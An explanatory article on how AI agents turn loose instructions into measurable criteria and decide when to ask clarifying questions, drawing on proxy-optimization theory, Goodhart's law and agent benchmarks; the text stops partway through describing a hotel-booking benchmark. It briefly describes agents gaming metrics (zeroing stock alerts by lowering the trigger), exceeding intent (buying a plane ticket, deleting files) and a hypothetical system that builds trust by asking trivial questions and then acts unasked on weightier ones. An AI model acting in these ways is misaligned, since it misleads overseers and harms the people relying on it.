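# How AI agents turn loose business instructions into measurable criteria, and when they ask first

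## From a loose instruction to a number

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that acts through tools. It can search a supplier's catalog, run code, fill in an order form or send an email, and it uses the result of each step to choose the next. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent similarly, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* adds that agents pursue goals with a degree of autonomy and adapt as inputs and circumstances change. This autonomy matters because people usually describe a job in a sentence or two and leave the rest to the agent.

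People write those instructions much as they would for a colleague. An office manager might tell a purchasing agent to "keep the office stocked with coffee and prioritize cheap." A colleague who has seen the cupboard and knows the budget can work with that. The agent has to place an order with a specific supplier, quantity and price, so it must first turn "cheap" into something it can compute for each offer and compare.

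This instruction is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the agent needs in order to tell which outcome the manager wants. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) uses *E* (explicit) for the information in the request and *I* (implicit) for the other information a good answer depends on. The ideal output is *f*(*E*, *I*), but the model receives only *E*. It has to estimate *I*, by reasoning or by asking, and its output is *f*(*E*, *Î*), where *Î* is that estimate. For the coffee order, *E* is nine words long, and *I* includes how much the office drinks, how long coffee keeps, and whether the manager is worried about this month's bill or the year's. An agent that places an order has in effect assumed some *Î*, even if it never wrote one down.

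### What "cheap" leaves open

"Cheap" is what linguists call a gradable adjective, like "tall" or "old", because it can follow "very" and has a comparative form. On a standard analysis, such adjectives place things on a scale. For "tall", the scale is height, and "Ana is tall" is true if Ana's height reaches some standard. That standard depends on context, above all on the comparison class, which is the set of things the speaker is comparing, so someone who is tall for a jockey may be short for a basketball player.

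Interpreting "cheap" requires a dimension (the price per kilogram, per order or per cup), a comparison class (the other offers on the screen, last year's supplier or supermarket coffee) and a standard for how low is low enough. Some gradable adjectives are easier to interpret. The standard for "full" is the top of its scale, so "keep the jar full" needs much less help from context than "keep the office stocked" does.

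Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, describes the missing standard as an open parameter, so that "tall" means "whose height exceeds *t*", with *t* left unset. A listener who hears that someone is tall can't rule out any height for certain, but shifts belief toward greater heights. Similarly, "prioritize cheap" excludes no coffee but favors the less expensive ones. Égré also points out that vagueness can also be about which features count and how to weigh them, as well as where the threshold sits. Vagueness about features is more troublesome for a purchasing agent than vagueness about the threshold. The agent can avoid setting a threshold by reading "cheap" as "cheapest" and taking the lowest offer, but it still has to decide which measure to compare offers on.

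### Three offers

Suppose the office drinks 1 kg of coffee a month, coffee keeps for three months, and the agent finds three offers.

| | Offer A | Offer B | Offer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 kg for $14 | 5 kg for $55 | 3 kg for $39 |
| Delivery | $6 | $10 | $9 |
| Total outlay | **$20** | $65 | $48 |
| Unit price, before delivery | $14 | **$11** | $13 |
| Price per kg, with delivery | $20 | **$13** | $16 |
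| Coffee drunk before it goes stale | 1 kg | 3 kg | 3 kg |
| Cost per kg drunk | $20 | $21.67 | **$16** |

B has the lowest unit price (the price divided by the quantity bought), with or without delivery. But the office will drink only 3 of B's 5 kg in time and throw out the rest, so it pays $65 for 3 kg, or $21.67 per kilogram drunk, which makes B the most expensive offer by that measure. An agent that carefully includes shipping costs can still miss this if it divides by kilograms bought instead of kilograms drunk. C is the cheapest per kilogram drunk, while A costs the least today.

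Each of these is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the manager wants. The agent has to choose among them and also choose the period to measure. Over one month, A is cheapest at $20. Over three months, C is cheapest at $48, compared with $60 for three orders of A and $65 for B. The agent also has to decide what level of supply counts as "stocked". It might mean that the cupboard never runs out, in which case ordering a 1 kg bag every month leaves no slack for a late delivery, or it might only mean that someone reorders when the bag looks low.

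"Prioritize price" can mean comparing options on price first and using everything else only to break ties. Under this strict reading, an agent would choose a blend that nobody will drink if it cost a cent less than the others. The instruction can also mean giving price more weight than taste or freshness, but it doesn't specify how much more. Most managers presumably mean this looser version, though the strict one is easier to compute.

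Finally, some limits go unwritten. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, observe that ordinary requests rely on shared context and on constraints that speakers expect listeners to infer. Here those might include a cap on spending without approval, a ban on subscriptions, or the fact that the office machine takes only whole beans. OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* gives an extreme hypothetical: a user outside Japan tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. Users cannot think of every such limit in advance, so a longer prompt will not fully solve the problem.

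### Vague, ambiguous, or just missing

The gaps in the coffee instruction differ in kind, and they call for different repairs.

A vague term such as "cheap" or "stocked" does not specify what to measure or what level qualifies. It also has borderline cases, such as Égré's example of a man 180 cm tall, for whom "is he tall?" has no absolute answer. The manager may not have an exact figure in mind for "cheap" either, so the agent cannot rely on getting one by asking.

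An ambiguous term has separate meanings, and the speaker normally has one of them in mind, so an agent can find out which with a single question. For example, "order biweekly" can mean twice a week or once every two weeks.

A missing fact is a different problem, because an instruction can be incomplete even when every word is clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker with three sisters who plans to visit "one of my sisters". The meaning is plain, but the phrase leaves out which sister. In another example from the entry, "I ordered filet mignon" does not specify whether the meat is cooked or raw. People know to expect it cooked in a restaurant and raw at a butcher's shop. Similarly, "coffee" does not specify beans or grounds, but a look at the machine shows which is needed.

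Missing facts can change the result even when the agent has picked a sensible proxy. If the coffee kept for five months instead of three, the office would finish all of B, which would then cost $13 per kilogram drunk and beat C. The agent can probably get the shelf life from the label and the office's consumption from old invoices, but these won't show whether the manager cares more about this month's cash or the quarter's total.

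Scholars disagree about whether vagueness is a form of ambiguity. Égré counts lexical vagueness as one, because a vague word can be made precise in many ways, but adds that those readings are close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), while the two meanings of "bat" are far apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favors keeping vagueness and ambiguity separate, because having many acceptable ways to sharpen a word is not the same as having two definite meanings. For an agent, the distance between readings probably matters more than the label. "Cheap" is vague by linguists' tests, but in a purchase it can still act like a word with several distant meanings. Moving a cutoff from $15 to $15.50 a kilogram will rarely change the order, but switching from unit price to total outlay changes it from 5 kg of coffee to 1 kg.

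Research on agents often uses the words more loosely. In *AM-Bench*, a set of test tasks for agents, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) call information ambiguous when it supports several reasonable interpretations, so vague terms count as ambiguous too. They call information missing when the task omits a key requirement. They also sort these gaps by whether the information concerns the goal, the context needed to reach it, or the constraints on how to reach it. Under that scheme, "stocked" is an ambiguous goal, the office's monthly consumption is missing context, and an unmentioned spending cap is a missing constraint.

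### Borrowing from measurement theory

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, which Jacobs and Wallach call constructs in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). Their examples include socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness. To operationalize a construct, researchers choose properties they can observe and assume how those properties relate to it. The crudest way to operationalize socioeconomic status is to assume it equals a person's income, which ranks a wealthy artist with a small income far too low. Some American health programs choose patients for extra care using the cost of their care as a proxy for need, but two people with equal needs run up different costs if one has trouble getting to a doctor.

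An agent can read the price of coffee off a screen, unlike social status, but the screen doesn't show what the manager wants from a "cheap" order. Jacobs and Wallach show that even measuring height involves assumptions, such as whether to count shoes or hair, or whether sitting height is the relevant measure for someone in a wheelchair. Deciding whether delivery counts toward the price of coffee requires the same kind of assumption.

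Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, split the process into four levels, and the coffee order fits them well. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by "cheap". The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, say "the lowest cost for coffee that the office will actually drink". The *measurement instrument* is the procedure that applies the definition:

cost per kg drunk = (price + delivery) ÷ the smaller of (kg bought) and (kg drunk per month × months the coffee keeps)

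The *measurement* is the result, $16 for offer C.

The split separates two complaints that sound alike. If the manager objects, "I meant keep this month's bill down," the definition was wrong, and the agent should have bought A. If the manager objects, "we drink two kilos a month, not one," the definition may be fine, but an input to the formula was wrong; with the right figure, B costs $13 per kilogram drunk and is the better buy. If the agent goes straight from the word to a formula, the manager sees only an order for 3 kg of coffee and has no definition to object to. Wallach and colleagues make the same point about evaluations of AI systems, arguing that without an explicit definition, other people can examine the choices behind a measure only indirectly, through the instrument.

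How good is a given proxy? Measurement theory splits this into reliability and validity. Reliability asks whether similar inputs give similar outputs. An agent that ranks the same three offers by unit price on Monday and by outlay on Thursday is not applying any stable notion of "cheap". Construct validity asks whether the measurements are meaningful and useful, and Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree, with seven aspects. Unit price makes a good test case:

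- **Face validity** (does it look plausible?): yes. It is an obvious way to compare packs of different sizes.
- **Content validity** (does it capture the whole of the construct?): no. It leaves out delivery and waste.
- **Convergent validity** (does it agree with measures already found sound?): if cost per kilogram drunk is such a measure, badly. B comes first on one and last on the other.
- **Discriminant validity** (does it pick up something else by accident?): in these three offers it ranks the packs exactly by size, largest first, so it may be measuring bulk as much as cheapness.
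- **Predictive validity** (does it forecast related quantities that are not part of it?): poorly. The offer with the lowest unit price gives the highest coffee bill for the quarter.
- **Hypothesis validity** (does it bear out what one would expect of the construct?): an office that buys cheap coffee should spend less on coffee than one that does not, and unit price gives no assurance of that. Some traditions fold this aspect into the previous one.
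- **Consequential validity** (what follows from using it?): every three months, 2 kg of stale coffee in the bin.

A proxy can pass the first check, plausibility, and fail most of the others. Plausibility is also the check a busy manager is most likely to apply when glancing at an order confirmation.

### What the agent can do about it

With the three offers in front of it, the agent has four options.

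An agent can pick a proxy without telling the person. The proxy it uses when the instruction names none is its default criterion, and a reading it acts on without telling the person is a silent assumption. This is fast and does no harm when the guess is right, but a wrong guess still produces a result that looks finished. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) warns that users of agents that research a question and write a report may get a well-cited answer to a different question, usually with no sign that information was missing. A confirmation for 5 kg of coffee at $11 a kilogram also looks finished, even if the agent guessed wrong.

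The agent can pick a proxy and say so: "I ordered 3 kg, which has the lowest cost per kilogram you'll drink, assuming you use 1 kg a month." This takes one line and gives the manager something to correct. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes an agent that is told to "reduce customer churn" (the loss of customers) and starts writing to the facilities team about office layouts. Its messages are baffling until it explains that customers of the sales reps in the noisy open-plan area leave at a 40% higher rate. A person can then check the data or call the project off. But a stated assumption only helps if someone reads it while the action is still reversible. In another example from the same document, an agent told to "organize my files" deletes what it takes to be duplicates, and a note afterward would not bring them back.

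An agent can check past orders, the budget, or a purchasing policy for evidence of what the manager wants. This works best for missing facts and is less reliable for preferences. Twelve earlier orders of 1 kg bags might show that the office likes small bills, or only that the last person to do the job never compared prices.

The agent can instead ask a clarifying question to settle what the instruction means. "What do you mean by cheap?" leaves the manager to work out the criterion. "Do you want the smallest bill this month, or the lowest cost over three months?" takes a few seconds to answer, and the answer distinguishes A from C. But asking interrupts the manager and delays the order until the reply comes.

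The agent can combine these approaches, for example by taking consumption from the invoices, asking about the bill, and mentioning the assumed shelf life in the confirmation. How much of this is worth doing depends on the offers as well as the wording of the instruction. If a fourth supplier sold 3 kg of the same coffee for $18 with free delivery, that offer would have the lowest outlay, the lowest unit price and the lowest cost per kilogram drunk. The agent would then have no reason to ask what "cheap" means, even though the word would be as vague as before.

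## Why a wrong measure does harm, and when a question is worth its cost

When one offer is best on every measure, an agent can use any of those measures without doing harm. The choice can do harm when the measures disagree, and the harm usually grows as the agent optimizes harder for the one it picked. This also helps an agent decide when to ask, because a question is worth the trouble only if a wrong guess would cause more.

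### Optimizing part of a goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about *L* attributes of the world and an agent whose proxy objective includes only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. The person's utility *U* and a cost function *C* both rise with every attribute. Only states with *C* ≤ 0 are feasible, which represents limited money, time or attention. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent keeps changing the world within these limits to raise its proxy, which is its only connection to what the person wants.

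Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that nothing can fall below zero. (The formulas are from the paper; the starting values and floors are made up for illustration.)

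| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | **14.1** | 14.1 |

The proxy rises the whole way, so someone watching only the proxy would see steady progress. True utility rises at first, because the system began with too little revenue, but then falls below where it started.

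The zeros in the last row follow from a general result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. If such an attribute were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on something the proxy includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Hitting a floor need not be a disaster, so their main theorem adds two conditions:

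- For every utility level *u*, the affordable states that are at least that good (ignoring the floors) form a compact set, meaning one that includes its boundary and doesn't run off to infinity. Loosely, if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either unaffordable or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor, so that life gets bad well before that attribute bottoms out.

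For any utility level, however low, optimizing a fixed proxy eventually brings the person's utility to that level or below, provided the floor is low enough. This holds for every optimization algorithm and every choice of proxy attributes that leaves something out. The compactness condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Each further unit of revenue adds less utility or takes more of everything else, and the agent keeps pursuing revenue even after the trade stops being worthwhile.

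### What checking in changes

If the person can step in at regular intervals to replace the proxy or switch the agent off, harm is no longer guaranteed, but this alone doesn't guarantee a benefit. The agent might destroy a lot of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in something it includes. To guard against that worst case, the person can do no better than switch the agent off immediately and gain nothing.

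Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an agent that wastes nothing, so it reduces diversity only when doing so increases revenue or engagement. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility it adds per unit of resources at the current state. If the proxy consists of the *J* most sensitive attributes, small improvements in the proxy also increase utility. In the table's first row, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers started with the right proxy. By the second row, all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the designers should have stopped optimizing that proxy, but they continued.

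The guarantee also requires the agent to act slowly relative to the time between check-ins. A monthly review may be enough for an agent that places four orders a month, but it gives much less protection against one that can rewrite every supply contract in an afternoon.

Another remedy is to hold everything outside the proxy constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. Combining this with regular updates that always trade the least sensitive attribute for the most sensitive one takes the person to the best feasible state, but it requires someone to know how sensitive every attribute is.

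### What exactly is wrong with a proxy?

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts that omitted features end at their floors but thinks the compactness condition fails to explain why that is bad. In one of Neth's examples, utility is the sum of two features, *x* and *y*, such as happiness and beauty. Neither can go below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy counts only *x*, so the agent ends at about *x* = 4.25, *y* = 0. If the world started at (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it started at (2, 2), utility rises from 4 to about 4.25, because *y* can lose only 2 before it reaches its floor, while *x* gains about 2.25. The example satisfies compactness wherever the world starts, so compactness is too weak to guarantee harm.

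It is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Proxies can do damage even when there is such a limit.

Neth offers two replacement conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best feasible state, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Optimizing the proxy then can't lead to the best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than today. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. The start at (3, 3) meets this condition, but the start at (2, 2) doesn't.

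For business instructions, Actual Balance seems the more useful test, because someone can apply it without a utility function. An agent that takes over purchasing from a competent manager can ruin much more than one that starts from an empty storeroom, because it inherits reliable suppliers and decent goods that "prioritize cheap" never mentions. All of these results are about the long run, though, and don't establish how soon the harm arrives. An agent choosing once among three offers is far from that limit. Neth allows that proxies may be fine if nobody optimizes them too hard.

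Neth is skeptical about changing the proxy over time, since anyone who could measure every feature and its sensitivity would hardly need a proxy. A more modest strategy is to stop when things get worse, but a manager who sees the bill every month and hears about quality only through complaints will be late to notice a drop in quality.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and an agent with a purchasing budget can encounter all four.

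Random error alone can cause *regressional* Goodhart. If the measure equals the goal plus random error, picking the highest score also favors a large error. Suppose true savings and errors vary independently between offers, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10. An offer that looks $20 better than average is then, on average, only $10 better. This effect is unavoidable with an inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, because the agent can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a score. In this example, the agent should halve each offer's apparent difference from the average. That leaves the ranking the same but stops the agent from overestimating the savings of the best-looking offer. If some sellers' figures are noisier than others, discounting them more can also change the ranking.

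In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization leads to extreme cases where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Similarly, a lower price may mean a better deal among ordinary offers, but a price 90% below the going rate may mean the product is counterfeit. Even extensive data on ordinary offers might not reveal this.

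*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone acts to change a measure but the action doesn't advance the goal. A teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, without teaching the students anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version of this in language models. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. An inventory agent judged on the number of low-stock alerts could reduce it to zero by lowering the stock level that triggers them.

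*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. Once sellers learn that purchasing agents sort by list price, they have a reason to cut the list price and raise the delivery charge.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the difference depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, with long tails, meaning occasional very large gaps, favoring harm. Suppose an agent is looking for the lowest price. If list prices are off by a few dollars either way, searching 10,000 offers instead of 100 probably just wastes effort. But if one offer in 5,000 is a scam that looks like the best bargain, the longer search makes the agent much more likely to find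 it.

### Treating the instruction as evidence

So far the agent has taken its proxy as given. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have it treat the stated goal as an observation about the real one, made by someone who had particular situations in mind. They assume that a designer tends to choose a proxy that would produce good results in the environment the designer was thinking of:

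P(proxy | true goal) ∝ exp(β × expected true value of the behavior the proxy produces in that environment)

The parameter β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true goal, given the proxy the designer chose.

The test was a grid world called Lavaland. A designer, Alice, rewards a robot for reaching a target and staying on dirt paths instead of grass. She has in mind a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the robot then faces maps that are 5% lava, which she never considered. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through the lava. A robot that reasons about Alice recognizes that it would have behaved the same way on her map whether or not she wanted it to avoid lava, so her reward is no evidence either way. It plans for the worst goal it still considers plausible and goes around. This reliably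 avoided the lava in the simpler versions of the test. Results were worse when the robot had to rely on a classifier that had never seen lava and could mistake it for the target.

People often work out what a speaker meant by considering what else the speaker could have said. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. An agent can reason the same way about purchasing instructions. If a manager wrote "prioritize cheap" when every supplier delivered free, list price and total price ranked the offers identically, so the agent can't tell from the instruction which one the manager meant. If a supplier later adds a delivery charge, the agent should become less sure that its proxy matches what the manager meant, even though the instruction hasn't changed.

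The method makes a robot so cautious that it avoids everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold in the paper's example. It also works only if something close to the true goal is among the goals the robot considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to fixing misspecified goals.

### Gaps that people leave on purpose

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses an analogy with contracts to argue that expecting the manager to write a better instruction is mostly hopeless. A complete contract would specify what to do and what to pay in every possible state of the world. Nobody writes one, because people can't foresee every state, thinking and drafting cost money, and no court could verify some of the terms. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" doesn't cover hurricanes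 or rotten peas. The paper concludes that misspecified rewards are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable." *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also treats alignment as a case of one party delegating to another.

Contract theory explains why adding metrics to a vague instruction can do harm. When only some parts of a job are measurable, strong rewards for those parts draw effort away from the rest. Teachers paid by test scores teach to the test, and mechanics paid by completed repairs do unnecessary ones. It can be better to weaken the incentive on the easy measure, or to leave it out. For an agent, this may mean giving price less weight than its precision seems to justify.

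Parties sometimes leave a term open on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. "Keep it stocked" may be that sort of instruction, from a manager who would rather settle unusual cases as they come up than imagine them all in advance. This is sensible only if the agent checks with the manager when such a case arises.

Law and custom fill many of the other gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker paid to carry boxes across a room who finds a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around this one, knowing that breaking things has consequences. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. Telling the robot to disturb as little as possible isn't enough, since the boxes might hold medical equipment that trauma patients need right away. Today's language models have read enough to know not to break the vase, but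 they are less likely to know that a particular office never buys from a supplier it fell out with last year.

### The price of finding out

Neth also defines the *ideal proxy loss* as the utility of the best feasible state minus the utility of the state the proxy leads to. In the happiness and beauty example, the loss is about 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.4. If discovering and pursuing the true goal uses up less than 2.4 in utility, doing so is better than following the proxy. An agent with a loose instruction faces the same comparison, except that its proxy might be right.

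Suppose the agent has a default reading that is wrong with probability *p*. Acting on it when it is wrong loses *L*. A question costs *c*, counting the person's time and the delay, and the answer would settle the matter. Acting now has an expected loss of *pL*. Asking costs *c* and removes that loss. So the agent should ask when

*pL* > *c*

If an agent has a 30% chance of error and a question costs $5, it should ask when a mistake would lose more than about $16.67. If a mistake would lose $40, guessing costs $12 on average, so the agent should ask. If a mistake would lose $10, guessing costs $3 on average, so it should go ahead. The agent is equally unsure in both cases, so a rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 80% confident" would make it ask in both, even though guessing costs less than asking in the second.

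*L* is the loss that remains after any repair. If someone will open the box and can return the goods for $6, the $40 mistake costs only $6, and the question isn't worth asking.

A compromise can also make a question not worth asking. Suppose a third option is $4 worse than the best choice under either reading. If the agent takes it, it loses $4 for certain, which is better than an expected loss of $12 or paying $5 to ask.

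The general version allows for any number of readings, actions and answers. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents, crediting the idea to work on decision theory from the 1960s. The agent holds beliefs *b* about what the person wants, and the value of acting now is the expected utility of its best action:

V(*b*) = max over actions *a* of Σ *b*(θ) U(θ, *a*)

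where θ runs over the things the person might want. For each candidate question, the agent imagines the possible answers, works out how well it could act after each, and averages:

VoI(question) = Σ P(answer) V(beliefs after that answer) − V(*b*)

The agent asks the question whose value exceeds *c* by the most, or acts without asking if no question's value exceeds *c*. When an instruction has two possible readings and the answer would settle which one is meant, the agent asks if *pL* > *c*, provided the default is its best guess.

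A fact can matter a great deal and still not be worth asking about, if the answer wouldn't change the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) includes a candy-blending task in which the agent's records have the wrong prices for two ingredients. The best achievable profit is $2,800, compared with $3,250 if the recorded price of glucose syrup were right. The best blend is the same at either price, so asking would only reveal the lower profit sooner. The maltose price does change the best blend, so it is worth asking about.

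### Doing nothing, asking, acting

An agent can also hold back. In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out when to do each, using LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read a person's email and offered to schedule the meetings it mentioned. From the text of a message, LookOut estimated the probability *p* that the person wanted something scheduled. Each response has one utility if the person does and another if not. Here are some made-up values:

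| | Person wants it | Person doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The expected utility of acting is *p*, of doing nothing 1 − *p*, and of asking 0.8. If the program can't ask, it should act whenever *p* is above 50%. If it can ask, it should do nothing when *p* is below 20%, ask when *p* is between 20% and 80%, and act when *p* is above 80%.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the person is concentrating on other work and an interruption lowers the value of asking to 0.6, the range for asking shrinks to between 40% and 60%, and at 0.5 it disappears. If an unwanted action is worse than the table assumes, say −1 instead of 0, the program needs to be 90% sure before acting without asking. LookOut let people set the utilities themselves, or just the two thresholds, which is roughly what a company does when it tells an agent to check before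 spending more than $500. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the person.

LookOut offered help without being asked, so doing nothing was usually safe. An agent that is already responsible for keeping a shelf full can't assume that doing nothing is safe, because the shelf empties while the agent waits.

### Where the rule strains

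This arithmetic depends on *p*, which the agent has to estimate. If the true chance of error is 30% but the agent believes it is 10%, it values a question about the $40 mistake at $4, decides not to spend $5 on asking, and takes on an expected loss of $12.

Dong and colleagues asked language models to state their own probabilities, which were reasonably accurate in a game of guessing animals and less so in medical diagnosis. The rule still matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Both losses came when the cost per question was high. On a mix of the two guessing tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, the rule scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative at a cost of 0.05 per question, but 1.38 against 2.28 at a cost of 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule should do at least as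 well on average as asking nothing, since it can always choose that option, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

Tang and colleagues don't use probabilities. For each fact the agent lacks, they compare how each plan would do if the fact were true and if it were false, and find the plan whose worse case is least bad. The loss in that case is the *regret*, which is zero if one plan is best either way. This method gives a far-fetched possibility as much weight as a likely one. It also requires an exact model of the problem, which the researchers had but a working agent usually doesn't.

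Their results suggest that agents don't choose questions by their value. Across 43 planning tasks, four frontier models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't. Asking many questions is therefore weak evidence of good judgment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield foresaw a more worrying version, in which a system earns trust by asking often about low-stakes matters and goes ahead without asking on the rest.

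The agent's estimate of *p* leaves out any reading it never thought of. If it is choosing between unit price and total outlay, but the manager is really concerned about a spending freeze that starts on Friday, the agent may put *p* at 5% when it is certain to be wrong. A multiple-choice question won't help much, because the right answer isn't among the choices. Dong and colleagues allow only closed questions, since the agent has to list the possible answers to compute a question's value. An open question ("is there anything about the budget I should know?") can catch what the agent missed, but it takes the person longer to answer and its value is harder to compute.

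A question is worth less if the answer leaves the agent uncertain, as "just be sensible" would. If the answer would reduce the chance of error from *p* to *q* instead of to zero, the question is worth (*p* − *q*)*L*, where *L* is the loss from a mistake. Going from 30% to 20% on a $40 mistake is worth $4, so a $5 question is no longer worth asking. People often give incomplete answers. When Tang and colleagues had 19 participants respond to agents' plans, 43% of the replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. A language model playing the same role left it out only 7% of the time, so agents tested only on simulated users may overestimate how much a question will help.

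Valuing questions one at a time can make them seem less or more useful than they are. In a ride-scheduling task, Tang and colleagues found that not knowing about a 25-minute limit on rides caused zero regret for an agent that knew only the records, but a regret of 0.141 (a loss of 14.1%) for one that knew every other missing fact. An agent that looks one question ahead would see no reason to ask about the limit at the start, and might settle on a plan before learning the facts that make it matter. In the same task, not knowing when one van had to be back caused a regret of 0.353 on its own, but only 0.007 once the other facts were known. Similarly, if the answer to either of two questions would be enough, the questions can seem worth $12 each but be worth only $12 together.

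Small questions also add up for the person answering. Ten questions that each save $6 and cost $5 all pass the test, but together they use $50 of someone's attention for a net gain of $10. This assumes that the tenth interruption costs no more than the first. Dong and colleagues make the same assumption, but note that real mental effort is harder to model. If each question costs a dollar more than the one before, only the first saves more than it costs, the second breaks even, and the other eight lose money. The cost also depends on when in the job the question comes. A manager may also be answering a dozen agents, each of which sees only its own questions.

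Standing instructions strengthen the case for asking, because one answer can apply to many orders. The $10 mistake that didn't justify a question can recur every week under "keep it stocked." If the agent remembers the answer and would otherwise repeat the mistake, one $5 question saves an expected $3 a week, or $156 over a year. If the manager would have noticed the problem after four orders, the question saves $12.

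## Experiments on what agents buy when the criterion is left open

A clarifying question is more useful when the agent's default criterion would be wrong, so it helps to know what agents buy when nobody tells them what to look for. Because this default is rarely written down, researchers infer it by giving an agent the same sort of choice thousands of times, randomly changing the prices and other details, and recording what it picks.

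### Recovering a criterion from choices

In a real market, expensive hotels usually have more stars and better reviews, so an agent that keeps booking them might be responding to the price, the stars or the reviews. If researchers set the prices at random, expensive hotels are no more likely than cheap ones to have these advantages, and researchers can attribute a consistent response to the price itself.

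They then estimate how much weight the agent puts on each attribute. The usual tool is the conditional logit, which the economist Daniel McFadden introduced in 1974. It gives each option *j* a score U(*j*), a weighted sum of its attributes, and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(agent picks *j*) = exp(U(*j*)) ÷ Σ exp(U(*k*))

where U(*j*) = β₁ × ln(price of *j*) + β₂ × (rating of *j*) + β₃ × (position of *j*) + …

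The sum Σ runs over every option on offer. The estimated weights, the βs, are the ones that make the recorded choices most likely.

Suppose two hotels are identical except that one costs 10% more. An agent with a price weight of −0.40 picks the cheaper one 51% of the time, and an agent with a weight of −7.02 picks it 66% of the time. If one hotel costs twice as much as the other, the figures are 57% and 99%.

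A large weight doesn't always mean a strong preference, because an agent that chooses consistently gets larger weights on everything than one that makes the same trade-offs erratically. The ratio between two weights is safer to interpret because it gives an exchange rate, such as how much more the agent will pay for a slightly better rating. That exchange rate is most of what a manager leaves out of an instruction like "prioritize cheap".

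### Twenty-nine models book a hotel

*PriceBench*, a benchmark of hotel choices, applies this method to 29 models from eight companies. It uses 179 real New York hotels, from one to five stars and from $45 to $1,650 a night. Each time a hotel appears, the benchmark redraws its price, room type, cancellation policy, breakfast, review score and number of reviews, while its name, stars, neighborhood and amenities stay the same. The model is told that it is booking a room for one night, sees two or three hotels, and must answer with a single letter. The prompt includes no budget or other preference. Every task runs twice, with the order of the hotels swapped the second time. Each model makes 7,200 choices in total.

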